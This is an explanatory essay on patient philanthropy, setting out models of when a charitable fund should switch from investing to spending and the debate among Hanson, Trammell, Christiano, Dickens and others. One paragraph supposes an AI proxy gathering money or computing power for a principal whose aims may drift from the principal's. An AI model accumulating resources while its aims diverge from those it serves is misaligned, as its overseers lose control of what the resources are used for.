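# Patient Philanthropy: When to Stop Investing and Start Spending

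## The choice between giving now and investing to give later

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money by default and spending it only when spending would do more good than further investment. The wait may last a few years or continue for centuries after the donor's death. The practical problem is to find a stopping rule, a condition for switching from investing to spending.

The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that common opinion about when to give is inconsistent. Almost nobody thinks that an 18-year-old who hopes to do good should skip university, or that Harvard should spend its endowment over the next few decades. Yet many people find it odd to suggest that an individual donor should invest now and give much later, and fanatical to suggest that she should borrow to give more today.

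### One donor and $1,000

Suppose a donor has $1,000. She can spend it today or invest it. If invested money grows by 5% a year after inflation (the rate of return, r), she will have about $11,500 after 50 years. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), a podcast interview about patient philanthropy, the same $1,000 grows to about $125,000 after a century and about $17 million after two.

The larger sum that investing produces doesn't by itself show that waiting is better. The donor also needs to know how much doing good will cost in 50 years, whether the fund will still exist, whether whoever controls it will still have the same goals, and how much other people will have spent on the same problem.

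Cost growth, c, is the yearly rise in what it costs to do one unit of good. If a charity can save a life for $3,500 this year and needs $3,570 next year, c is 2%. Over fifty years, that multiplies the cost by 2.7, so the $11,500 buys what about $4,260 buys today. At 5% cost growth the donor gains nothing by waiting, and at 7% her $11,500 does less good than $400 would do now. It is not obvious in advance whether c is positive or negative. As the world gets richer, there are fewer people a donor can help cheaply, which raises c, while research and new organisations create new opportunities, which lower it. MacAskill guesses that the first effect is stronger.

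Funds can also be lost to expropriation, which means seizure, confiscatory tax, court order or a change in law, as when Henry VIII took the property of the English monasteries. If the chance of losing everything is 1% a year, a fund has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, and the expected value of the $4,260 falls to $2,580.

Even if a fund survives, its money may end up serving different aims because the aims of whoever holds it change, which is called value drift. MacAskill's example is a donor who grows richer and comes to believe, conveniently, that nobody has strong duties to give. A donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to registered charities, would stop that donor from keeping the money, but not from picking worse charities. Not every change of mind is a loss, and MacAskill would defer to a future self who had reached new values through careful reflection. If the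 chance of a bad change is another 1% a year, the expected value of waiting drops to about $1,560.

The donor's $1,560 is still more than $1,000, but it may do less good if other funders have increased their spending in the meantime. η measures how fast extra spending at one time loses value. At 0 it loses none, and at 1 each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. With η at 1, a donor who finds twice as much money already going to malaria will do half as much good with her next dollar. So if others double their real spending over the 50 years, her $1,560 will do only as much good as $780 would have done at the start, and she should have given then. MacAskill thinks growth in other people's giving is a mild reason to give early, since American charity has stayed at about 2% of a growing economy.

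The 2% and 1% rates here are illustrations, not estimates, but the result changed from an elevenfold gain to a loss while the return stayed at 5%. This is why MacAskill suspects that investment growth, the factor people discuss most, may be the least important. Thirty years at 5% multiplies a donation by 4.3. By his figures, the US government spends about $7 million to save one more life at home, while a bednet charity spends about $3,500. A donor who learned of that gap by waiting would gain far more from the knowledge than from 30 years of investment returns.

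Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. In MacAskill's example, priming a bomb hidden in a wood to kill a child in a hundred years seems no less wrong than priming it to kill one next week. Most patient philanthropists accordingly set their pure time preference at or near zero. The discount rate, δ, is pure time preference plus the yearly chance that the fund, or its purpose, is lost. The donor above had no pure time preference and ran two risks of 1% each, so her δ was 2%. *The Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction alone. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* includes expropriation and value drift as well as that kind of catastrophe. Leaving other funders aside, a donor gains roughly r − c − δ by waiting a year, which is 1% for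 the donor above.

### Where the modern debate came from

The philosophers Dan Moller (2006) and Laura Valentini (2011) raised the possibility of holding back aid to save more people later, and both treated it as a surprising conclusion. Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, pressed the idea hardest. In a passage from about 2008, which *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes, Hanson observed that a 2% annual return over 12,000 years multiplies money so much that even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of delivery, the expected gain is a factor of 10^100. He meant this more as an accusation than as investment advice, arguing that people who feel no urge to invest for the distant future cannot claim to care about it much.

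One commenter on that post replied that the risk of loss compounds as well. At a 1% chance of ruin each year, the odds of money lasting 12,000 years are about 4 in 10 to the power 53. That is a smaller objection than it looks, because a 2% return still outruns a 1% risk, and the expected sum stays absurdly large. The essayist Gwern Branwen went further, citing an estimate that 99% of organisations die in any given century. That works out at about 4.5% a year, and a 2% return cannot outrun it. So the argument depends on whether the yearly return exceeds the yearly chance of ruin, and the huge numbers add nothing to it. (They also assume that an economy can grow for 12,000 years without meeting a physical limit, which seems unlikely.)

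Hanson makes the moral point more gently in Overcoming Bias' *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*. He imagines a hole in space that turns any small item into a million copies and sends them to another Earth, and asks who would refuse to toss in some food or a gold coin. Compound interest does the same for future people, and at 5% it multiplies money a millionfold in about 283 years. In one variation, which accounts for the risk of losing the investment, the hole works only once in a thousand tries but then delivers a thousand times as much. The parable leaves out growth in the cost of doing good. A coin does as much good on the other Earth as it does here because the people there are much like us, but people in 283 years may be so rich that a million coins would matter little to them.

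By 2013 Hanson had come to think that even the comparison between returns and economic growth was unnecessary. In *If More Now, Less Later*, published on Overcoming Bias, he reasoned from the behaviour of the people donors want to help. Someone who saves a dollar must expect its proceeds to help her more later than anything she could buy with it today, including medicine or training that would benefit her later. So unless the recipients of charity save nothing and borrow all they can, they should expect more help from a donor who invests first. On this argument, positive returns are enough to justify waiting, provided that future needs are as great as present ones.

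Hanson acknowledged that his argument depends heavily on that proviso. He accepted that a donor should give now if she believes that worthy recipients are running out, or that the present is a time of unusual need or danger. He thought his example of Benjamin Franklin's two-century trusts had distracted readers from his more modest advice, which was to wait until near the end of one's life to give. He blamed the law for the shortage of funds that last much longer, arguing in Overcoming Bias' *Let Us Give To Future* that many people would give to the distant future if courts and legislatures allowed it.

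Hanson had defended the plan at Berkeley in 2013 alongside Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. Hassenfeld argued that the world is improving so fast that the best opportunities are running out. Childhood vaccination was the great bargain of the 1960s, but by 2013 about 80% of children had it. Scott Alexander, who wrote about the evening in Slate Star Codex's *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, found this answer unexpectedly good. He then tried to refute Hanson with a rough calculation. He supposed that $10,000 given to Ethiopia would be worth about $150,000 there after 50 years, while investing it would yield $300,000. Waiting came out ahead unless there was more than a 70% chance that catastrophe or technology would make the gift useless first. Alexander had expected the opposite result, and he warned that the calculation had more problems than he could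 list.

One of those problems, Alexander's assumption that the benefits of the gift to Ethiopia would compound for 50 years as shares do, was already in dispute. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar assumption in GiveWell's *Give now or give later?* (2011), guessing that the "interest rate on empowering people" was higher than the rate on savings. Paul Christiano, in *Giving now vs. later*, accepted that the very poor can earn 20% a year or more on extra money but denied that this is a reason to give sooner. He argued that the benefits of a gift spread from the recipients to their neighbours and customers, and eventually grow no faster than the world economy. If the benefits grow 5 percentage points faster than the economy for 15 years and then slow to the ordinary rate, they roughly double relative to the economy, whether the donor gives this year or next. A donor who waits a year therefore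 gets a year of market returns in place of a year of ordinary economic growth, a gain that Christiano put at 1 to 2 percentage points. On this view she should hurry only if that doubling is shrinking by more than 1 or 2% a year. The argument looks sound wherever returns exceed growth, which has been true of American shares over the past century but is much less clear for money in a bank.

These exchanges took place mostly on blogs among effective altruists, people who use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with what they have. Wise (2013), a summary that shares Christiano's title *Giving now vs. later*, lists sixteen items. Nearly all of them deal with delays of years or a working life, often in the context of global poverty.

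Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, based his case for giving later on the impatience of ordinary investors. His 2018 post *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* sets out the basic arithmetic. If investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year, then the cost of welfare must be rising by only about 5% a year. A donor without that impatience does 2% more good for each year they wait. This gives a reason, missing from Hanson's version, to expect returns to stay ahead of cost growth. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) builds the idea into a formal model and concludes that patient funders should usually invest most of their resources. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) works out how patient and impatient funders respond to one another.

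### Where people now stand

Hanson and Trammell remain the best-known advocates of waiting. Christiano also leans toward waiting, but for a different reason. In *The best reason to give later*, he argues that a few activities produce most of what donors learn, and that effective altruists should put most of their other giving into learning or savings.

On the other side, Peter Hurford defends donating every year in *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) points out that poor people who receive the money today could put it in an index fund themselves, and asks why a foundation should overrule them if they would rather spend it. A patient funder can answer that the poor of 2126 also have a claim to the money, and that nobody living can speak for them. Whether that answer is convincing depends on how much weight one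 gives to the wishes of people alive now, which no estimate of r or c can settle.

Many people favour a mixture. Karnofsky preferred to give a set percentage of his income each year, because regular giving teaches the donor something and lets charities plan, and because he feared that postponing for long would become an excuse. He kept the option of giving more when an outstanding opportunity appeared. The 2026 dispute is over how much to save for an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for holding most of the money until then. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of the budget before the end of 2029,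 and argues that 30–50% would be better.

The choice between giving now and investing also arises when AI systems gather resources for people. An AI proxy acquires and manages resources on behalf of a person or group, its principal. If the principal hasn't yet decided what the resources are for, the proxy would collect flexible ones, such as money or computing power, that can serve many ends. The principal then faces the same unknowns as a donor who invests: the later cost of those ends, the risk of seizure, the spending of rivals, and above all the chance that the proxy's aims no longer match the principal's. Gwern Branwen drew a similar comparison while arguing against perpetual trusts. He argued that later managers can capture a fund with a loose charter, while a rigid charter can hold it to a purpose that has become pointless, and he compared this difficulty to that of writing a goal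 for a powerful AI. The issue is pressing because of the strategy-stealing assumption in AI safety, roughly that people with AI help can gain flexible influence as effectively as any rival AI system could. This assumption supports gathering resources first and choosing ends later.

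## Models of one funder in steady conditions

The simplest models of when to spend assume that a cause has only one funder and that the rates of return, cost growth and loss never change. No real fund is in that position, but the models give exact answers and show which rate matters most in which circumstances. They build on the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a nation should save, with a charitable fund in place of the nation and grants in place of consumption.

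### When every dollar does as much good as the last

A donor who gives $1,000 to a charity with a budget of $100 million can ignore diminishing returns, since her gift barely changes what the next dollar buys. For her, η is close to 0.

With continuous compounding, a dollar she holds for t years does e^((r − c − δ)t) times as much expected good as a dollar she gives today. This multiple grows with t only if r − c exceeds δ, so she should give nothing while r − c is above δ and everything once it drops below.

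If the rates never change, this rule gives only extreme answers. With r − c at 4%, she should never give if δ is 1%, and she should give everything today if δ is 5%. A date in between requires at least one rate to change. Suppose r is 5%, δ is 1%, and c starts at 2% but rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year as cheap opportunities run out. After 20 years r − c has fallen to 1%, and she should give. Each original dollar then does 22% more good than it would have done at the start. If she gave ten years too early or too late, it would still do 16% more good than at the start, so a moderate error in timing loses little. The drop below δ has to last, because a donor who gives during a two-year dip misses the gains after r − c recovers.

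Foresters face the same problem when they decide when to fell a tree. A tree gains value quickly when it is young and slowly when it is old, so an owner who can earn 3% at the bank should fell it when its growth in value slows to 3% a year. The tree corresponds to the fund, its growth to r − c, and the bank's interest to δ. The German forester Martin Faustmann showed in 1849 that an owner who means to replant should fell the tree sooner, because it occupies ground where a young tree would grow faster. Most grants have no equivalent of replanting, but an early grant that attracts new donors does, and that is a reason to give sooner than the simple rule says.

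### When extra spending loses value

A foundation that supplies most of the money in its field can't treat η as 0. Its first million each year goes to the best projects and its fiftieth to weaker ones, so it does better to spread its spending over time. In the standard model, if it spends s in a year, the value of one more dollar that year is proportional to s^(−η). Doubling the year's spending halves that value when η is 1 and quarters it when η is 2.

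To find the best plan, measure all sums by the good they would buy at today's costs, so that the fund grows at r − c before spending. Under the best plan a dollar must do the same expected good whichever year the foundation spends it, because otherwise it could improve the plan by moving a dollar from a worse year to a better one. A dollar held until year t does e^((r − c − δ)t) × s(t)^(−η) of good. That stays constant over time only if spending grows each year at the rate

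g = (r − c − δ)/η.

The fund must grow at the same rate g. If it grew more slowly it would run out, and if it grew faster the foundation would pile up money that it never used. A fund that earns r − c and grows at g pays out the difference, so the spending rate is

r − c − g = [δ + (η − 1)(r − c)]/η.

Sempere's *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers* (2020) derives the growth of spending with optimal control theory, the branch of mathematics that finds the best path over time. It then gets the spending rate by the same argument about the fund's growth.

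If r − c is 4% and δ is 1%, a foundation should spend 1% of its fund a year when η is 1 and 2.5% when η is 2. On a fund of $100 million, that means $1 million or $2.5 million in the first year. Spending then grows by 3% a year when η is 1 and by 1.5% when η is 2, so the foundation with the lower η spends more each year after about 61 years.

At η = 1 the term containing r − c vanishes, and the best spending rate is simply δ. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, which is a reason to spend less now. It also makes the foundation richer over its lifetime, which is a reason to spend more now, and at η = 1 the two effects cancel exactly. Above 1 the wealth effect is the stronger, so that with η at 2 a rise in r − c from 4% to 6% raises the best spending rate from 2.5% to 3.5%. (Uncertain returns push the other way when η is above 1. With η at 2 and returns that vary by 8 percentage points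 from year to year, the 2.5% falls to about 2.2%.)

With η at 1, then, the foundation's main task is to estimate δ, and errors can greatly reduce the good it does. If the true δ is 1% and the foundation spends 2% a year, it will do as much good as the best plan would with 26% less money. The equivalent loss is 18% if it spends 0.5% a year, and 91% if it spends 5%, roughly the minimum that American law sets for private foundations.

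These numbers change somewhat if the funder can also pay for research that makes later grants more effective, as in one of Sempere's models. With η at 1.1, returns of 6%, δ at 0.5% and some progress in knowledge that the funder doesn't pay for, both direct grants and research spending grow by about 4.7% a year, which implies that the funder spends roughly 1.3% of its capital a year. It spends about $1 on research for every $2.80 of direct grants, though Sempere warns that this split depends heavily on a guess about how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.

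Diminishing returns can also create a best time to give for a donor who will make only one gift. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* originally used η = 1, but its author explains in the comments that the model yields a best time to donate when η is above 1. (GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59.) Suppose η is 2, the donor's fund grows by 5% a year, the recipient's income grows by 2%, and the gift would raise that income by 10% if she made it today. Waiting makes the gift larger relative to the recipient's income, but each additional dollar then does less good, and the recipient is getting richer without the gift. If she faces no risk of loss, the best time to give is when the gift would raise the recipient's income by half, which takes about 54 years, whereas with η = 1 it would always be better to keep waiting.

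### The splurge that never happens

If η is 0.5, with r − c still at 4% and δ at 1%, the formula gives a spending rate of −2% a year. A negative rate means that no best plan exists. Here, spending would have to grow by 6% a year, which a fund earning 4% can't support.

The problem is easier to see if the funder spends everything in a single year. Her fund grows by 4% a year, but with η at 0.5 the good it does grows only with the square root of the sum, so by 2% a year. The risk of loss takes away 1% a year, so each year of delay adds 1% to the expected good, and spending everything after two centuries does 7.4 times as much as spending it today. Whatever date she chooses, waiting another year would do more expected good, but if she never spends, she does no good at all.

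A best plan exists only if δ is greater than (1 − η)(r − c). If r − c is 4% and δ is 1%, η has to exceed 0.75. Magill (1981), in *On a Class of Variational Problems Arising in Mathematical Economics*, studies the general problem and finds that whether a best plan exists over an infinite horizon depends on similar inequalities between the technology and the planner's preferences. Sempere's research model does not meet the condition when η drops from 1.1 to 0.9. In a second model, where the funder can also recruit people to the cause, η must be at least about 0.86 for a best plan to exist.

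A funder who can move between many causes may face an η well below 1. Most estimates put η between 1 and 4, but they measure how quickly extra income loses value for one person, so they are weak evidence of how quickly grants lose value.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found a similar failure in a model of a whole economy. If a planner adds up the welfare of the average person in each period, a best path exists only if the discount rate is zero or higher. If the planner instead counts every person equally and the population keeps growing, the rate must be above zero. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that savings allow a later burst of consumption, and the later it comes, the more people share it. Delaying is therefore always better, and in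 the limit the planner saves everything. Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

Potužák, drawing on Olson and Bailey (1981), argues that even without population growth, compound interest can expand consumption beyond any limit over an endless horizon, so people should save almost all their income. That conclusion is too strong for a funder, because with η at 2 and r − c at 4%, the formula gives a spending rate of 2% a year even when δ is zero.

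Several changes to the assumptions remove the paradox. One is a higher δ, which was Koopmans's solution for a growing population. For the funder with η = 0.5, δ would have to exceed 2%.

Setting a deadline is another way to avoid the difficulty. In the discussion of Koopmans's paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a participant attributes the difficulty to the open-ended future, since it does not arise with a finite horizon. But a deadline gives the funder little help in choosing this year's budget, because the answer depends almost entirely on the date, which she has no good way to pick. She should spend 0.3% of her fund in the first year if she must finish within 100 years, but only 0.04% if she has 200.

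A limit on growth is more convincing. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) models an economy where output grows in proportion to capital until a scarce resource sets a ceiling. A very patient planner invests until capital reaches the ceiling, in finite time, and then keeps consumption constant forever. Charitable funds face a ceiling too, because no fund can outgrow the world economy. For the funder with η = 0.5, an optimal plan exists again once r − c falls permanently below 2%. At 1.5%, she should spend 0.5% a year.

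Shiell's own solution is to rule out any path on which consumption ever falls. Early generations save to build up capital, later ones agree to consume no more than the economy can sustain, and no one saves for a later burst of consumption. The rule works because extra capital in Shiell's economy earns less and less. It would not help a funder whose returns stay at 4%. Her spending would already rise every year, and she could always improve the plan by spending less at the start.

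The political theorist Matthew Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, objects to the paradox on grounds outside the models. He doubts that invested resources can benefit people for many centuries, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. He also argues that no plausible theory can require one generation to save nearly everything, because the same requirement would apply to every later generation in the same position and keep everyone poor for ever. A charitable fund that waits impoverishes nobody in this way, beyond the people it might have helped, but the same reasoning applies to its trustees. If each board has good reason to leave the spending to the next, the fund never does any good, so the trustees need a fixed rule or date more than another calculation.

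### What goes into δ

Patient philanthropists usually set pure time preference, which is part of δ, at zero. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, asks whether people may care more about nearer generations, as they do about closer relatives, and replies to objections from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Even if this argument succeeds for a parent or a government, it is of little use to a funder who aims to help strangers.

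Discounting for the chance of extinction is less controversial, because a fund can do nothing for people who never exist. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, use this chance to justify discounting within a utilitarian theory.

In 2020 Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy and investing, made the best-known attempt to estimate the whole of δ for a charitable funder. He ignored pure time preference and listed the events that would make a fund useless to its founders. He then estimated the yearly probability of each event from whatever forecasts, surveys or historical counts he could find.

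| Event | Yearly chance | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001–0.2% | Published forecasts and surveys |
| Superintelligent AI that makes money useless | 0.001–3% | Forecasts of when AI will match humans |
| Economic collapse | no estimate | |
| Expropriation | 0–0.05% | Nationwide seizures in 23 countries since 1900 |
| Value drift or failure of an institution | 0.5% | A quick survey of old foundations, and the lifespan of nations |
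| Value drift of an individual donor | 10% | Surveys of effective altruists |

Dickens put the total for an institution at between 0.5% and 2.3%. The upper ends in the table add up to about 3.8%, so his total appears to rest on a lower figure for AI, 1.78%, which he took from surveys of experts. Even that figure is doubtful, because he treated a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2013 and 2050 as 1.1% a year, when it works out at 1.9%. His figures also predate the recent rapid progress in AI. A superintelligent AI counts towards δ only if it leads to extinction or makes resources so plentiful that money no longer matters, and Dickens thought resources would probably keep their value.

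He doubted that the extinction figure could last. At 0.2% a year, humanity would have about one chance in 500 million of surviving another 10,000 years, which seems implausibly low for a 200,000-year-old species. He therefore expected the long-run δ to consist mostly of value drift, at about half a percent. Estimates of extinction risk itself differ by far more than a factor of two. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, or about 0.2% a year, while a commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* guesses that the chance of extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million.

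Readers raised several objections to Dickens's essay. One pointed out that the Catholic Church has lasted a thousand years but now promotes quite different things than it did in the 11th century, so counting surviving institutions understates how many drift. Another asked why Dickens left out partial seizures, since two chances of losing half a fund seem about as bad as one chance of losing it all. He replied that partial losses lower r and only total losses belong in δ. But he admitted that the standard model fails for total losses. With η at 1 or more, a year without spending is infinitely bad, so a funder who took the model literally could accept no risk of ruin. When he limited the size of the loss in rough calculations, he got about the same spending schedule.

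The distinction between δ and r matters in practice because funders can turn a risk of total loss, which raises δ, into a steady loss, which lowers r. Ten like-minded foundations in ten countries, for example, are unlikely to all lose their money at once. If each has a 1% chance per year of losing everything, together they lose a fairly steady 1% a year. Spreading the money this way lowers both δ and r by one percentage point. By the formula, the best spending rate then falls by one point whatever η is, from 2.5% to 1.5% in the example with η at 2.

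The hardest question is whether to count changes in opportunities as part of c or δ. Dickens considered these changes the largest factor, allowed them anything from −10% to +10% a year, and added them to δ to keep the mathematics simple. This makes no difference at η = 0, where c and δ have the same effect. At η = 1, a 2% annual rise in costs leaves the funder's spending rate unchanged if she counts it as c, but raises the rate by two percentage points if she counts it as δ. The change belongs in c if every project in the field becomes more expensive, and in δ if the problem itself is going away, so that even a generous budget would soon achieve little. Dickens's own conclusions depend on this choice. He suggested a δ of 0.5–1% for global poverty, and a negative one for neglected causes where donors are learning fast, which would mean holding back until the learning slows.

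Published discount rates also mix these things together. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to charity, described its rates in a reply on the forum thread *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*. The report on its own impact used 3.5% for best-guess estimates and 5% for conservative ones. It took the 3.5% from the British government's Green Book because it wanted a transparent rate that was easy to justify. More than half of that rate allows for people getting richer, which belongs in c. A funder who used 3.5% as δ with η at 1 would spend several times too fast. GiveWell also combines a wealth effect with an allowance for uncertainty over time, and *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommends using only the uncertainty part for health benefits.

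### Reading δ off the market

In his later essay on reverse engineering the discount rate, Dickens tried to avoid guessing how likely each disaster is. In Ramsey's model, consumption grows at (r − δ)/η, so anyone who knows the return on investments r, the growth rate of consumption and η can solve for δ, the discount rate that ordinary investors use. Subtracting their impatience from δ gives the rate for a patient funder.

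He applied this to 16 countries from 1870 to 2015. The median δ was 2.2% with η at 1, about 4% with η at 0.5, and slightly negative with η at 2. Harvard's endowment, which spent an average of 4.2% a year between 2003 and 2019, implied a δ between 3% and 4.5% with η at 1. The dividends and share buybacks of large American companies implied 4.6%. The median answer in a survey of economists was 0.5%, though the question did not separate impatience from the risk of catastrophe.

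Dickens concluded that the method doesn't work. Estimates of η vary too much, and so do estimates of ordinary people's impatience, which ranged from 0% to 6% a year in one set of surveys, depending on the wording of the question. The model also predicts that consumption and investment returns rise and fall together, but in the data their correlation was only 0.14. This is the most serious problem because it undermines inferring δ from market returns, whatever values one chooses for the other terms.

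This leaves a range of about 0.5% to 2% for an institution, and Dickens argued that narrowing it might be the best use of charitable money. One commenter objected that his calculation started the funder with one unit of wealth, which made small changes in δ look far more important than they would be for a large fund. The waste figures for η = 1 don't depend on the size of the fund, and they suggest that an error by a factor of two wastes between a fifth and a quarter of the budget. That would justify a lot of research by a billion-dollar foundation but very little by someone who gives $1,000 a year.

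### When the rates don't stay put

A funder who doesn't know δ should give her lower guesses extra weight instead of simply averaging them all. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* cites the economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible rate determines the average rate over long periods. This is because a fund that survives for centuries probably faced a low risk all along. At η = 1, the funder should spend a fraction of the fund equal to one divided by the number of years she expects the fund and its purpose to last. If δ is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the average is about 1%, but the expected lifetime is 525 years, so she should spend only 0.19% this year.

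A δ that falls over time has a similar effect. Suppose the world faces a 2% yearly risk for 20 years and 0.2% afterwards. The steady formula gives a spending rate of 2% a year if it uses today's δ, but 0.28% if it uses the expected lifetime of about 350 years. In a similar model, Dickens found that the best rate today was only slightly above the long-run rate. He added that under other reasonable assumptions the best rate today equals today's δ, so the funder has to know how the risk falls, not only that it does. Trammell lets costs, interest and discount rates vary together over time, and allows for other funders who respond to what the patient one does.

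Steady models also assume that good projects are always available to fund. *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination* (Kosowsky 2024) instead models a spender with a fixed stock of resources and a known deadline, whose chances to spend arrive at random and vary in quality, much as proposals do at a funding agency. This spender has to weigh each proposal against better ones that might arrive before the deadline. In a steady model, a funder who turns down a proposal can fund an equally good one next year, at a price that has risen by c.

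## Models of several funders with different patience

Few causes have only one funder, and funders who share a cause rarely give the future the same weight. A patient funder who follows the single-funder formula ignores what others are already spending. In the 2021 paper on public goods, Trammell worked out what a patient funder should do after taking that spending into account. In many cases, she should spend nothing for decades or even centuries.

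Economists had studied shared funding long before this, but by Trammell's account they almost always assumed that every funder discounts the future at the same rate. (Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017), in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, are an exception, for a good that comes as a whole or not at all.)

### Why the impatient pay first

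Trammell's model has one public good, something that several funders value and none can keep for themselves, such as malaria control or basic research. Each funder has a fixed budget for it and decides only when to spend. Unspent money earns the same return for everyone. The good done in a year depends on η and on the total spent that year, whoever spends it. The funders differ only in their discount rate, δ. In the examples below, δ is 4% for the impatient funder and 0.5% for the patient one. The 0.5% could consist entirely of the risk of loss.

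Suppose the impatient funder starts by planning as if he were alone. His best plan spreads the money so that, by his standards, a dollar does the same good whichever year he spends it. The patient funder's annual discount rate is 3.5 percentage points lower, so to her a dollar in year 20 of his plan does twice as much good as a dollar at the start, and a dollar in year 40 does four times as much. She therefore keeps her money until his spending has run low. Since she will fund those later years, any money he had saved for them does more good, by his standards, if he spends it sooner. They end up with a single date at which his money runs out and she starts spending.

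Trammell calls this intertemporal polarization. Economists already knew that funders who disagree slightly about which projects matter most end up paying for almost entirely separate projects. In Trammell's model, funders who differ even slightly in patience end up paying for separate years. If two funders have equal budgets and discount at 1% and 0.9%, the first pays for everything for 75 years and the second pays for everything after that. But the split matters little when their patience is this close, because by the second funder's standards a dollar in year 75 does only 8% more good than a dollar today.

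### The switching date

When η is 1, a short calculation gives the date T when the patient funder takes over. All sums are in present value, so investment growth drops out. BI and BP are the budgets of the impatient and patient funders, and δI and δP are their discount rates.

From T onward the patient funder is alone, so she follows the single-funder rule and spends a fraction δP of her fund each year. She has spent nothing before T, so her fund is still worth BP and her spending starts at δP × BP a year.

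Before T, only the impatient funder spends, and the present value of his annual spending falls at a rate of δI a year. If it has fallen to s when he runs out of money at T, the present value of his total spending is s × (e^(δI × T) − 1)/δI, which must equal his budget, BI.

The two levels must match at T. If spending jumped up at that date, the patient funder would gain by moving some money to just before it. If spending dropped, the impatient funder would gain by holding some money back until just after it. So s equals δP × BP, and solving for T gives

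T = (1/δI) × ln[1 + (δI × BI)/(δP × BP)].

With rates of 4% and 0.5% and equal budgets, T is about 55 years. If the patient fund is a thousandth the size of the other, T is about 225 years. Because of the logarithm, cutting a small patient fund to a tenth of its size adds only about 58 years to T. The table also shows how much T depends on the patient funder's δ and on η.

| Patient fund compared with the impatient one | δ of 4% and 0.5%, η = 1 | δ of 4% and 2%, η = 1 | δ of 4% and 0.5%, η = 2, r − c = 4% |
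|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 15 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Equal | 55 years | 27 years | 26 years |
| A hundredth | 167 years | 133 years | 130 years |
| A thousandth | 225 years | 190 years | 187 years |

The rate of return doesn't appear in the formula. Both funds earn it, so at η = 1 a higher return makes both richer without changing who should pay in a given year. At η = 2, raising r − c from 4% to 6% shortens the wait for equal funds from 26 years to 19.

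Suppose that impatient funders have $1 billion for a cause, a patient funder has $1 million, and r − c is 5%. The impatient funders spend $40 million in the first year and raise this by 1% a year until they run out after 225 years, when they are spending about $380 million a year. By then the $1 million has grown to about $76 billion, and 0.5% of that is about $380 million. The patient funder should start spending when everyone else's yearly spending on the cause has fallen to a fraction δP of her own fund, a rule she can apply without knowing anyone else's discount rate.

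Trammell gave similar figures when answering a question about the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He said that a perfectly patient funder who shares a narrow cause with one ordinarily impatient funder of the same size should start spending after about fifty years. If she wants to raise human consumption in general, she is in effect sharing the cause with everyone who spends money on themselves, and Trammell guessed that she would have to wait perhaps a thousand years. The formula also gives about a thousand years if she has $1 million and the rest of the world has $500 trillion and a δ of 2%. Trammell added that such a fund would probably not last that long, although waiting would still have the highest expected value. A fund with a 0.5% risk of failing each year has less than a 1% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

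The assumption of fixed budgets is the weakest part of the model, because real causes keep attracting new money from taxpayers and donors. Suppose that other funders spend $1 billion a year on a cause, raise this by 2% a year forever, and ignore what the patient funder does. With $10 million, 5% returns and a δ of 0.5%, she should start spending after about 324 years, or about 481 years if returns are 4%. The return affects when she should start again here, because the others are spending new income instead of drawing down an invested fund.

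### When funders respond to each other

T assumes that both funders commit to a full schedule at the same time and that each knows what the other will do. Trammell compared this with several other cases.

In the simplest model, the impatient funder cares only about his own giving. Economists call this warm-glow giving, and it is common among real donors. He spends 4% of his fund every year, whatever anyone else does. If the two funders have equal budgets, the patient one starts spending after about 49 years.

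The patient funder waits longer to start spending when the impatient funder cares about their combined spending, because he knows that she will pay for the later years and so has less reason to save for them. With equal budgets, he spends 4.5% of his fund in the first year instead of 4%. Bouchard accuses patient funders of free-riding because they leave the early work to others and then take credit for the results, but in this model the impatient funder free-rides too.

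The less patient funder gains more if he can commit first, because he can then plan to run out early, knowing that the more patient funder will have to take over. With equal budgets, he should spend 5.2% of his fund in the first year and use it up after about 37 years instead of 55. At that point he is still spending 2.4 times as much as she will spend when she takes over. She would prefer him to make the money last, but once he has committed, her best response is to take over when it runs out.

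The last case is the most realistic. Neither funder can commit to anything, and each continually decides how much to spend based on what both have spent so far. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither funder would want to change alone. This case has many equilibria, only some of them wasteful, whereas each earlier case has just one, which is wasteful. The impatient funder still has something like the advantage of moving first.

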